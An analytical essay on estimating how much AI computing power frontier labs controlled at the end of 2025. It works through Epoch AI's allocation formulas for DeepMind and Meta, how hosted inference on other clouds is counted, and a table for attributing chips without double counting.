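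Forecasts of Anthropic's power for the end of 2026 also differ. OpenAI's memo forecast 3 to 4 gigawatts, while outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May gave 5 to 6 for each lab. OpenAI may have underestimated Anthropic again, but Anthropic also signed several large contracts between the memo and Epoch AI's article, including the Colossus lease.

When a new power figure appears, last year's conversion rate won't be safe to use, because the mix of chips can change. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported in November that the cloud company TensorWave would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips, about a quarter of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI has also made deals for Trainium chips and for a custom chip from Broadcom, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic now uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and according to its filing, it can choose the chips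 for a leased building after committing to the building. For both labs, a figure in gigawatts will be much more useful if it comes with the share of each chip type.

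## Separating an in-house lab from its parent company's fleet

Google DeepMind has published no power total, and no one has reported a cloud bill for it, so neither of the methods used for OpenAI and Anthropic works. Trackers have to start with all the chips Google owns and estimate what fraction goes to DeepMind instead of search, advertising, YouTube and cloud customers.

Google doesn't publish how it divides its computing between its in-house AI lab and the rest of the company. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported that the company's AI researchers "have to get in line" for chips. Search and cloud are competing for the same TPUs, according to the copy of the story in Advisor Perspectives (2026). It quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who said "every TPU has three suitors". Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process"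 for deciding who gets them.

### The formula for DeepMind

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about three-quarters were TPUs and the rest Nvidia chips. Google was buying so quickly that even a lag of about one quarter would leave nearly a third of its chips not yet running. Epoch AI therefore counts 69 percent as operational, or 3.42 million H100e. It then splits that fleet into a half that serves Google Cloud and a half that serves the rest of the company, and estimates DeepMind's share of each:

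3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 90 percent range is 1.01 to 2.55 million. Epoch AI attributes about 600,000 H100e from the Cloud half to DeepMind because Google Cloud sells businesses access to DeepMind's Gemini models, and Epoch AI counts the chips that run Gemini as DeepMind's. The other 975,000 or so come from the internal half and cover DeepMind's research and training as well as Gemini for consumers.

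### Evidence for the three shares

The 50 percent share for Cloud is the best supported of the three, but the statements behind it are imprecise. On the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said that "just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute" would go to Cloud in 2026. At a conference a month later, Ashkenazi forecast "approximately half or just over half" for 2026, according to a transcript published by Alphabet (2026). For 2025, Epoch AI relies on a news article that reported a similar expectation for that year.

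It is also unclear whether Google is splitting power, money or computing speed in half. Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said half of the company's capital spending was going to Cloud. Capital spending includes buildings and covers only what Google is adding, so its split may not match that of the chips already running.

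The estimate doesn't depend much on Cloud's share of the fleet. If Cloud had 60 percent instead of 50, and DeepMind's share of each part stayed the same, DeepMind's total would fall by 5 percent.

The 35 percent figure for DeepMind's share of the Cloud half is a guess with a rough upper limit. Epoch AI reasons that Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to run its models for all its customers, and that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did. Gemini for businesses therefore probably used less than 1 million of the roughly 1.7 million H100e in the Cloud half.

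Google's Nvidia chips suggest a slightly lower ceiling on DeepMind's share. Ashkenazi said that Google predominantly uses TPUs for its own work, so most of its Nvidia chips presumably go to cloud customers. Those chips would make up about half of Cloud's half of the compute. The rest of Cloud's half would have to cover both Gemini for businesses and the TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic and others, so a DeepMind share much above 50 percent seems unlikely.

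Usage figures don't help much, because converting tokens (pieces of text) to chips requires knowing how many tokens each chip can process. Alphabet reported in February 2026 that businesses were putting more than 10 billion tokens a minute through its models. Google also said it had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78 percent during 2025, so the number of tokens each chip processes may have changed during the year.

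DeepMind's 57 percent share of the internal half is the most uncertain number in the formula. Some of the evidence comes from an expense line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which the company says mainly reflects shared AI research and development. The line came to $16.8 billion in 2025, but it also includes philanthropy, legal costs and some fines, so Epoch AI estimates that AI research and development was running at $15 billion to $20 billion a year by December. For comparison, OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute.

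Turning this expense into chips requires guessing the hourly cost of a chip and the share of the expense that went to compute. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's compute costs less than $1 per H100e-hour, because TPUs are cheap and DeepMind pays no cloud company's profit margin. At $1 an hour, one H100e costs $8,760 a year. Half of the $17.5 billion would then pay for about 1 million H100e, or 58 percent of the internal half, and a quarter would pay for 500,000, or 29 percent. Running the Gemini app, which had more than 750 million monthly users, would require chips beyond either figure. Epoch AI treats the expense line as weak evidence and leaves this calculation out of its model.

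SemiAnalysis's estimate that about 40 percent of Google's compute went to DeepMind training would imply a much higher share. Google Cloud's half doesn't include that training; SemiAnalysis notes that the Cloud division's accounts leave out DeepMind's training costs. Training would therefore take up 80 percent of the internal half, leaving about 340,000 H100e for the Gemini app, search, advertising, YouTube and everything else.

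That seems too little. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta, whose advertising revenue is similar to Google's, implies that Meta used about 830,000 H100e to recommend posts and ads and for other core business. If Google needed as much, DeepMind's share of the internal half would be about 51 percent. The Meta figure is also partly guesswork, but it fits Epoch AI's 57 percent better than SemiAnalysis's 80 percent. SemiAnalysis may also be using a different measure or a different estimate of Google's fleet. Google's statement about Cloud is vague, but it deserves more weight because Google knows how it allocates its chips.

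### How far the DeepMind estimate can move

Epoch AI says DeepMind's share of Google's whole fleet could plausibly be between one-third and two-thirds. The table applies several shares to the low end, median and high end of Epoch's 90 percent range for Google's operating fleet.

| DeepMind's share | Fleet of 2.62 million | Fleet of 3.42 million | Fleet of 4.55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.87 million | 1.14 million | 1.52 million |
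| 46% (Epoch AI's median) | 1.21 million | 1.57 million | 2.09 million |
| 51% | 1.34 million | 1.74 million | 2.32 million |
| Two-thirds | 1.75 million | 2.28 million | 3.03 million |

With the median estimate of Google's fleet, DeepMind passes OpenAI's median of 1.74 million H100e at a share of about 51 percent. Its share would reach that level if it had 67 percent of the internal half instead of 57, or 45 percent of the Cloud half instead of 35, and both figures are well within Epoch AI's ranges. DeepMind would also pass OpenAI's median with no change in its share if 76 percent of Google's chips were running instead of 69.

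The estimated growth in DeepMind's computing power during 2025 comes mostly from growth in Google's whole fleet. Epoch AI's median estimate for DeepMind rose from the equivalent of 420,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.58 million a year later, while DeepMind's assumed share of the fleet rose only from 44 to 46 percent. Epoch AI calls the 2024 share "a fairly unprincipled guess". The two estimates are therefore poor evidence that Google gave DeepMind a larger or smaller share of its chips in 2025.

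The 2025 shares shouldn't be carried forward to 2026 either. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Some of Cloud's recent growth comes from selling TPUs outright. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that these sales brought in about $1.2 billion in the second quarter, and that Anthropic is buying more than 20 percent of TPU shipments from then until the end of 2027. They also argue that Cloud has won a fight with DeepMind over Google's compute. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than DeepMind by 2029 (2026, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*).

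The formula starts with Google's fleet, which excludes chips Google sells. Chips it rents out are included, but they reduce DeepMind's share of the Cloud half. If Cloud's share of the fleet rose to 55 percent and DeepMind's share of Cloud fell to 20 percent, DeepMind would have 37 percent of the fleet, with its share of the internal half unchanged. It could still have more chips than in 2025, because Google's fleet is growing quickly.

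### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta has no cloud division, so Epoch AI needs only one share, the part of Meta's own chips that its frontier lab uses. It then adds the capacity that Meta rents from other companies:

1.72 million × 0.52 + 91,000 ≈ 983,000 H100e

Epoch AI gives a median total of 996,000, with a 90 percent range of 606,000 to 1.64 million. The median of a simulated total usually differs a little from the sum of the medians.

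The other 48 percent of Meta's chips mostly run recommender systems, the models that choose posts and ads. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but the lab could still have received more than half of the chips, because capital spending also includes things unrelated to AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of the spending is on AI and recommenders receive 21 percent of the total. Together with the 30 percent not spent on AI, that puts the core business at 51 percent, yet the lab still receives 70 percent of the AI spending.

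Analysts' estimates are closer to an even split. Some analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis's figure of about half covers only the compute Meta added in 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures, Meta's operating fleet grew by about 1.16 million H100e that year, and the lab started the year with 248,000. Half of the growth would bring the lab to about 830,000 by December, or 48 percent of Meta's chips. If the lab had started with almost nothing, the same share of the growth would have given it only about 34 percent.

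Meta's rented capacity was small at the end of 2025 but could soon be large. Meta had signed deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius worth roughly $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully running, if the Oracle deal lasts six years. CoreWeave's filing for early 2026 shows that Meta was still paying it at most about a third of the full rate. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Meta was spending about $1.06 billion a year on rentals in December 2025, with a 25 percent chance that it was spending nothing. At the same price per chip, the full deals would provide about 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, which a 2026 estimate based only on the chips Meta owns could miss.

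The estimate for Meta's lab is about as uncertain as the one for DeepMind, but it supports a firmer comparison with OpenAI. To match the median estimate for OpenAI, the lab would have needed about 96 percent of Meta's operating chips, leaving almost none for Meta's recommender systems.

### Two figures for SpaceXAI

Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI had all of Colossus to itself until the first lease to Anthropic in 2026, so its estimate for the end of 2025 attributes all of Colossus's compute to the lab. The two Colossus sites had at least 554,000 H100e then. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100e for other sites and rented chips, based partly on the spending figures in SpaceX's prospectus. The lab rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle in 2024 to train Grok 2 and may still have been using them.

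Epoch AI has published two totals. Its announcement gives 615,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 551,000 to 700,000, while its methodology gives 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000. The lower figure is the sum of the two parts:

554,000 + 61,000 = 615,000 H100e

The 20,000 difference comes from a second group of 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2. Epoch AI gives a one-third chance that at least some of them were running by December 31, so they add to the total in a third of its simulations. This raises the median of all the simulations to 635,000.

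That reconciles the two medians but not the two ranges. The announcement's range starts at 551,000, below the 554,000 that the methodology treats as fixed. The announced estimate therefore probably came from a different version of the model, in which the Colossus figure was uncertain. Epoch AI's changelog lists only the initial release on September 3, so it doesn't explain the change. The 635,000 figure is better to cite because its inputs are public. But Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images suggests that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January, so 615,000 is an equally reasonable single best guess.

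The assumption that SpaceXAI used all of Colossus also leaves no chips for X, the social network that SpaceX reports in the same business segment. If X's recommender systems ran on some of Colossus's chips, the rule Epoch AI applies to Meta would exclude those chips.

### What counts as frontier work

For Google and Meta, Epoch AI counts compute used for basic AI research as well as for frontier models. It says this work doesn't separate cleanly from "core business" uses, and that it has no general definition of a frontier use. For example, it doesn't say whether a model that generates video should count.

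DeepMind's computing is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. Epoch AI, for example, classifies AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, in two different ways. In its methodology for users, it counts them as DeepMind's because a Gemini model writes them, but in its guide to chip ownership, it groups them with ad recommenders, separate from the work of internal labs. Google has also been adding Gemini models to its advertising system to match ads with searches. A tracker would attribute the chips running those models to DeepMind if it went by the model, and to the advertising business if it went by the purpose.

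Counting by model makes the comparison with OpenAI fairer, because OpenAI's total includes every chip that runs ChatGPT for its customers, whatever they use it for. But it can also make a lab look larger when its research capacity hasn't grown. For example, DeepMind's total would rise if Google replaced an old search model with Gemini on the same chips.

A broader definition would raise the estimates substantially. Counting all of the internal half of Google's fleet, plus Gemini for businesses, gives 2.3 million H100e instead of 1.58 million. Counting all of Meta's chips, owned and rented, gives 1.8 million instead of about 1 million. Both would be larger than OpenAI's total. A narrower definition, limited to research and training, would give DeepMind about 500,000 to 1 million H100e based on Alphabet's expense line, compared with about 900,000 for OpenAI.

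What counts as the lab can also change. Epoch AI's Meta estimate covers all of Meta Superintelligence Labs, although a core team within it, called TBD, works on the most advanced language models. SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor in 2026, and Epoch AI will probably combine Cursor's compute with SpaceXAI's, which would raise SpaceXAI's total even if neither team got new chips.

A tally should state which products it includes and list research and training separately wherever there is enough evidence. For DeepMind and Meta's lab, there isn't yet enough evidence for a precise split.

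### The labs inside Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon also have internal teams that build large AI models, but Epoch AI has no estimate of either team's compute. It presumes that they use much less than the labs at Google and Meta, whose models appear to be much more advanced. But in May 2026, it also said that the two teams could be "quite compute-rich", given the size of their parent companies. Epoch AI believes that the five labs it covers had the most compute (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

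Ownership figures set only a loose limit on an in-house lab's compute. If the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, subtracting Google and Meta leaves about 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Perhaps 5 million of those were running. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had rented all their compute from these three companies, about 2 million would have been left for other cloud customers, the companies' own products and their labs. One of these labs would have needed about a third of that 2 million to match SpaceXAI.

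That seems like a lot for a lab with less advanced models, but no public evidence rules it out. A tally should therefore list both labs as "no estimate" instead of leaving them out, because readers could easily mistake a missing row for a zero. To fill those rows, a tracker would need the same kind of evidence that exists for Google, starting with a statement from each company about how much of its AI compute goes to outside customers.

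## Deciding who gets the chips that serve a lab's models on another company's cloud

Hosted inference means running a lab's models for customers through another company's cloud service. For example, a business that already uses Amazon's cloud can send requests to Anthropic's model, Claude, through an Amazon service called Bedrock. Amazon runs the model on its own chips, bills the customer and pays Anthropic its share. Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, and Microsoft has long sold access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

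Chips used for hosted inference do the same work as the chips behind ChatGPT or the Claude app, but the lab has less control over them. OpenAI can move chips from ChatGPT to its researchers if it accepts slower service. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI doesn't have operational control over the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, so OpenAI can't move those. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may also lack control over the chips that other companies use to host its models.

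Whether to count hosted inference could change a lab's total by about 10 to 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's methodology.

### Who pays for the chips

Epoch AI attributes hosted chips to whoever pays for them, so it includes them in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic books the whole $100 as revenue, pays Amazon for the chips, and gives Amazon a share of the revenue. If a customer spent $100 on OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2025, OpenAI booked only $20, and Microsoft paid for the chips.

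Anthropic's method is called gross accounting. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that US accounting rules allow both this method and OpenAI's, and that Anthropic treats the cloud companies as distributors of its product. OpenAI has complained to investors and staff that gross accounting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. OpenAI estimated that its own method would have cut Anthropic's annual revenue rate in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion.

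The dispute over revenue could also affect compute estimates. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figure may subtract both the cloud companies' share of revenue and the cost of the hosted chips. If Anthropic did its accounts that way, its reported compute bill would shrink, and a tracker that estimated chips from the bill would get a lower total even though Anthropic's models ran on the same number of chips.

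According to Epoch AI, a renegotiation in April 2026 ended OpenAI's share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. The change doesn't affect the totals for the end of 2025. Amazon now hosts OpenAI's models too, and trackers shouldn't assume that its contract has the same terms as Microsoft's.

### Anthropic's share, before and after its prospectus

Epoch AI estimates that hosted inference made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It had no direct figure, so it worked backward from the fees Anthropic paid to cloud companies:

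1. Anthropic reportedly paid them $360 million in revenue shares in 2025.
2. The cloud companies reportedly get about half of the gross margin, which is what remains of the revenue after the cost of serving customers. If that margin was 40 to 80 percent, their share was 20 to 40 percent of sales.
3. Dividing $360 million by those percentages gives hosted sales of $900 million to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settled on roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue from inference.
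4. Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training. Hosted inference was therefore less than half of 20 to 25 percent of the total, or roughly 10 percent.

A confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus has since provided a better figure for the third step, according to a Reuters account relayed in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Sales through Amazon's and Google's platforms came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on those sales, or 16 cents per dollar.

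The reported fees were therefore almost exactly right, but Epoch AI's assumed fee rate was too high. If the cloud companies got half of the gross margin, a 16 percent fee implies a margin of about 32 percent, which is below the range Epoch AI considered.

The last step also needs the share of Anthropic's compute that went to inference. Epoch AI's own numbers imply about 45 percent:

47% of revenue × 45% of compute ≈ 21% of Anthropic's compute

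That is about 250,000 H100e, twice Epoch AI's estimate, but it is probably too high for two reasons. First, customers can buy software through a cloud company's marketplace even if that company doesn't run it, so some of the 47 percent may be sales of services that Anthropic runs itself. Second, the calculation assumes that each dollar of revenue requires the same compute. Free users of Claude on Anthropic's own website use chips without bringing in revenue, so hosted inference probably accounts for a smaller share of compute than of revenue. A range of 10 to 20 percent seems reasonable.

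Hosted inference doesn't seem to have used a larger share of Anthropic's compute in 2026. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Less than a third of that period's compute bill went to serving customers, so multiplying the two shares, as before, gives at most 16 percent of compute.

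The fees rose much faster than the sales. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the public filing, which attributes most of a jump in sales and marketing costs to a $2.7 billion increase in fees to channel partners. If nearly all of that went to cloud companies, they received about 35 cents of each dollar of sales they made, up from 16 cents in 2025. That would fit an arrangement to split the gross margin, because Anthropic's compute costs fell from 251 percent of revenue in early 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). At those rates, a tracker who applied the 2025 fee rate to the 2026 fees would estimate more than twice the actual sales.

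In a May 2026 article, Epoch AI said that hosted inference would raise Anthropic's total by roughly 25 percent, a higher figure than in its September methodology. That addition would be about 20 percent of the new total, which is close to the figure based on the prospectus. But Epoch AI treated hosted inference as an addition to Anthropic's total in May and as already part of the total in September, so adding 25 percent to the September total would count the hosted chips twice.

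### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because Microsoft pays for the chips and hasn't published how many it uses to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI's reported 2024 inference costs of $1.8 billion presumably exclude what Microsoft spent to run them. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's costs were significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue than the Microsoft products based on its models.

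That comparison gives a rough upper bound. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, which leaves at most half for inference. If Microsoft used no more compute to run OpenAI's models than OpenAI did, the chips Microsoft used for this equaled at most 50 percent of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI's May article gave the same upper bound, with about 25 percent as its main estimate. The September methodology instead gives "up to roughly 25%" as a high estimate, which would be about 435,000 H100e.

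These estimates also depend on which Microsoft products count. A software company that pays Azure for access to an OpenAI model could have bought that access from OpenAI, which is a reason to count the chips involved as OpenAI's. The case is weaker for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which is built on a licensed model, because Microsoft decides what the product does and who gets it. Trackers that include hosted inference should state whether they also count products like Copilot.

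### One rule for both labs

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's published medians. The table shows the ratio when the same rule applies to both labs. Epoch AI hasn't published the ratios in the table, which are calculated here from its medians and the shares above.

| Treatment of hosted inference | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | Ratio |
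|---|---|---|---|
| As published: Anthropic's included, OpenAI's excluded | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 |
| Excluded for both, at 10% of Anthropic's total | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 1.6 |
| Excluded for both, at 20% of Anthropic's total | 1.74 million | 0.95 million | 1.8 |
| Included for both, at 25% on top of OpenAI's total | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 1.8 |

With these inputs, OpenAI's lead is larger than in the published figures if either rule is applied consistently. The last row uses Epoch AI's high estimate for OpenAI, so its ratio of 1.8 is near the top of the range that counting hosted chips would give. If Microsoft's hosted chips added only 10 percent to OpenAI's total, the ratio would be 1.6.

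The table also depends on Epoch AI being right about what the published totals include. Epoch AI thinks, but isn't sure, that OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts leaves out the chips Microsoft uses for hosted inference. It reasons that reports of Anthropic's compute spending likely include hosted inference. But Anthropic's total for the end of 2025 comes from a power figure in OpenAI's memo to investors, and OpenAI may have left hosted inference out of that estimate, as it did when it criticized Anthropic's revenue. If so, 1.5 would already be the ratio without hosted inference, and including it for both labs would give 1.5 to 1.6.

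These differences are all smaller than the uncertainty in the totals. With OpenAI's total held at its median, Anthropic's 90 percent range gives ratios from 1.0 to 2.1. Still, a tracker can easily use one rule for both labs, while it can do little to improve a leaked power estimate.

### Three tests for attributing the chips

A tracker could attribute hosted chips to whoever pays for them, whoever earns money from them, or whoever can move them to other work. These three criteria produce different results for the two labs.

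| Test | Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud | OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the chips? | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Who earns the revenue? | Anthropic, after paying a fee | Mostly Microsoft, with 20% for OpenAI until the 2026 change |
| Who can redirect the chips? | Probably the cloud company | Microsoft |

The payment test's main advantage is that it suits the available evidence, since a lab's compute bill covers only the chips it pays for. Payment can also indicate a claim on capacity. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts can require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. If those terms cover hosted inference, Anthropic is much like a tenant with reserved chips, but if it pays only when customers send requests, it is closer to an on-demand customer.

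The problem with the payment test is that two labs can get different totals from the same physical arrangement because their contracts differ. Amazon running Claude and Microsoft running an OpenAI model are doing nearly the same thing, and neither lab gets extra research capacity from it.

Revenue is a worse basis for attributing chips. Microsoft used as many as 435,000 H100e to host OpenAI's models, and under a revenue test all of them would have dropped out of OpenAI's total when it gave up its share of the revenue, even if every chip kept running the same models. It is also unclear how to treat a partial share. Counting a fifth of the chips because OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue would reflect its income, but not the compute that runs its models or the compute it can use for something else.

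The third test is the best for judging what a lab could train, and it probably excludes hosted inference for both labs. Franzen notes that Anthropic has sometimes wanted more computing capacity than cloud providers would supply. According to 龙, the confidential prospectus also warned that cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate compute. Both points suggest that the cloud companies decide how many chips Anthropic gets.

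Anthropic has some indirect influence over these chips, but it can't reassign them the way a company can move chips between two of its own teams. It could stop selling Claude through Amazon and try to rent the chips this freed. But it would lose a large part of its revenue, and Amazon could rent the chips to someone else.

A tracker can reasonably include hosted inference when measuring how much of the world's compute runs a lab's models. Including it also makes comparisons with Google DeepMind fairer, since Epoch AI's total for DeepMind includes Gemini served through Google Cloud. In May, Epoch AI estimated that hosted inference of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might use up to about 5 percent of the world's operating compute.

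The most useful tally would list hosted inference separately, so that readers can include or exclude it. For the end of 2025, it would show OpenAI with 1.74 million H100e of its own and up to about 435,000 hosted, and Anthropic with 0.95 to 1.07 million of its own and 120,000 to 240,000 hosted. Epoch AI has said it will consider a separate category if Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models becomes a large part of the world's compute. By Epoch's high estimate, that use already took up more than two-thirds as much compute as SpaceXAI's fleet had.

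## Adding up the totals without counting chips twice

Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic used about 1.19 million. Adding the two gives 6.17 million, which is too high because both figures include the TPUs Anthropic rented from Google.

Neither company has published the size of the overlap, but Epoch AI's model gives a rough upper limit. In that model, Amazon's Trainium2 chips provided about 540,000 H100e of Anthropic's total. The other 650,000 H100e came from TPUs and Nvidia chips, some of which Anthropic rented from Amazon. The sum therefore counts at most about 650,000 H100e twice.

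Adding whole lists makes the error much larger. Chip vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and the five labs in the users dataset had about 6.1 million available. Adding the labs to a full list of owners would give about 26 million, roughly 6 million more than vendors had sold.

### One cell for each chip

A table with owners as rows and users as columns prevents double counting. Each chip goes in one cell, where its owner's row meets its user's column. The row totals show how many chips each owner has, the column totals show how many each user has, and both sets of totals add up to the same grand total.

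This table covers chips in operation at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e. A question mark means there isn't enough public evidence to give a figure.

| Owner | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta's lab | SpaceXAI | Everyone else | Total owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | ? | ? | 1.58 | ? | 0 | ? | 3.42 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.72 |
| SpaceX | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
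| All other owners | ? | ? | 0 | ? | 0.06 | ? | 10.3 |
| **Total used** | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.58 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 9.9 | 16.0 |

The totals are Epoch AI's estimates or remainders calculated from them, so they don't add up exactly. "All other owners" includes Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, the neoclouds and Chinese companies. The zeros are assumptions, for example that DeepMind used only Google's chips.

The eight unknown cells depend on how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's lab each rented from Google. If those three numbers were known, the rest could be found by subtraction. For example, if Anthropic had rented 400,000 H100e from Google and the other two labs nothing, Google would have had 1.44 million left for its other products and customers, and Anthropic would have rented its remaining 790,000 from other owners.

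The estimates in the table are not fully consistent. The 16 million total comes from a May 2026 article in which Epoch AI put Google's operating fleet at around 4 million H100e, while the 3.42 million for Google comes from the September methodology. Combining them adds the difference, about 600,000 H100e, to the row for all other owners.

A tracker could split that row by company using evidence from individual sites. Abilene would account for at least 255,000 H100e in Oracle's row and OpenAI's column, and New Carlisle for up to 471,000 in Amazon's row and Anthropic's column. Microsoft probably supplied much of the rest of OpenAI's compute, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much.

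### CoreWeave, Microsoft and Microsoft's customers

When Microsoft subleases a CoreWeave chip to one of its own customers, the chip belongs in CoreWeave's row and the customer's column. Microsoft is an intermediary, so the chip isn't counted under its name, though a good table would mention Microsoft in a note. A tracker who added up CoreWeave's fleet, Microsoft's cloud capacity and the customer's usage from separate company statements could count the same chip three times.

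CoreWeave's filings suggest that these subleases could be large. The figures through 2025 come from its *2025 Annual Report*, and the latest come from its quarterly filing, *1Q26 10 Q* (2026).

| Period | Largest customers' share of CoreWeave's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Top three customers, 73% |
| 2024 | Top two customers, 77% |
| 2025 | Microsoft, 67%; no other customer reached 10% |
| First quarter of 2026 | "Customer A", 45%; "Customer B", 20% |

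Customer A is almost certainly Microsoft. CoreWeave warns that its letters may refer to different customers from one filing to the next, but the same filing also gives Customer A's share for the first quarter of 2025, which was 72 percent. A customer that large in one quarter would very likely have passed 10 percent for the year, and only Microsoft did. (Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion but gives the 72 percent as a figure for all of 2025.)

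Customer B's identity is less certain, though Epoch AI thinks it is almost certainly OpenAI. CoreWeave expected both OpenAI and Meta to become significant customers, but Meta signed its main contract later and that capacity was due to come online during 2026, so OpenAI is the better guess. The answer also affects Meta's total, because if Customer B were Meta, Meta would have been paying CoreWeave about $1.6 billion a year in early 2026, twice the maximum Epoch AI infers.

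Customer C may be a tenant that was still waiting for capacity. It provided less than 10 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter but accounted for 22 percent of what customers owed the company at the end of March, and CoreWeave sometimes invoices customers before it delivers. That would fit Meta, though the filing doesn't name the customer.

Microsoft's falling share of CoreWeave's revenue doesn't mean it was giving up chips. It paid CoreWeave about $3.4 billion in 2025, and 45 percent of CoreWeave's roughly $2 billion in quarterly revenue in early 2026 comes to $3.6 billion a year. At the August 2025 survey prices, that would rent about 260,000 to 320,000 H100e. An estimate based on power capacity is similar. CoreWeave had over 850 megawatts of active power at the end of 2025, which would be about 760,000 H100e at OpenAI's average of 890 per megawatt, and 45 percent of that is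 about 340,000.

These filings show who pays CoreWeave, but not who uses the chips that Microsoft rents. The users could be OpenAI, Microsoft's own products or any of Microsoft's cloud customers. Without better evidence, those chips belong in CoreWeave's row under "unknown user". Adding them to OpenAI's 1.74 million would be a mistake even if OpenAI uses them, because that total comes from the power capacity of all the data centers OpenAI uses and should already include them.

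Customer shares also go out of date quickly. CoreWeave's revenue reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168 percent from a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Applying the first-quarter shares to that revenue could easily credit Microsoft with chips that CoreWeave had installed for someone else.

Google is a different case, because it leases GPUs from SpaceX at Colossus while renting out its own TPUs to Anthropic and others. The formula for a company in this position is:

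compute used = compute owned − compute rented out + compute rented from others

The Colossus GPUs go in SpaceX's row, and the TPUs that Anthropic rents stay in Google's. Adding the Colossus GPUs to Google's owned fleet would count them twice, and recording only the difference between the two rentals would hide both. If Google runs Gemini on the GPUs, they belong in DeepMind's column under Epoch AI's rule. If Google rents them to a cloud customer, they belong in that customer's column, and Google is an intermediary like Microsoft.

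### Records and contracts that appear twice

Databases of individual clusters can count chips twice even when they cover only owners. In the GPU Clusters database, Epoch AI creates a new record when an upgrade substantially changes a cluster. The "Builds Upon" field links a record to the earlier phase, and the "Superseded by" field links it to a later phase that is already operational. Each field is filled in for about 30 of the 482 records.

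Adding up linked records can greatly overstate a cluster's size. Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 H100e to 200,000 and then to 276,000. If each phase had its own record, the three would add up to 576,000, more than twice the site's actual total. For a total on a given date, a tracker should count only the latest phase that was operational by then. The dated quantities in AI Data Centers create the same risk. The quantities listed for Abilene on five dates add up to about 2.7 million H100e, for a campus with 1.02 million.

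A third field, "Possible duplicate", marks records that may describe the same machine as another record. Epoch AI flags a record if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of duplication, and puts the flag on whichever record has less information. Removing flagged records avoids double counting but can leave out real chips. For example, a record of 100,000 H100e with a 30 percent chance of being a duplicate should add 70,000 to the expected total. Keeping the record counts all 100,000, and removing it counts none. The documentation currently shows no flagged records, perhaps because Epoch AI removes likely duplicates before publication.

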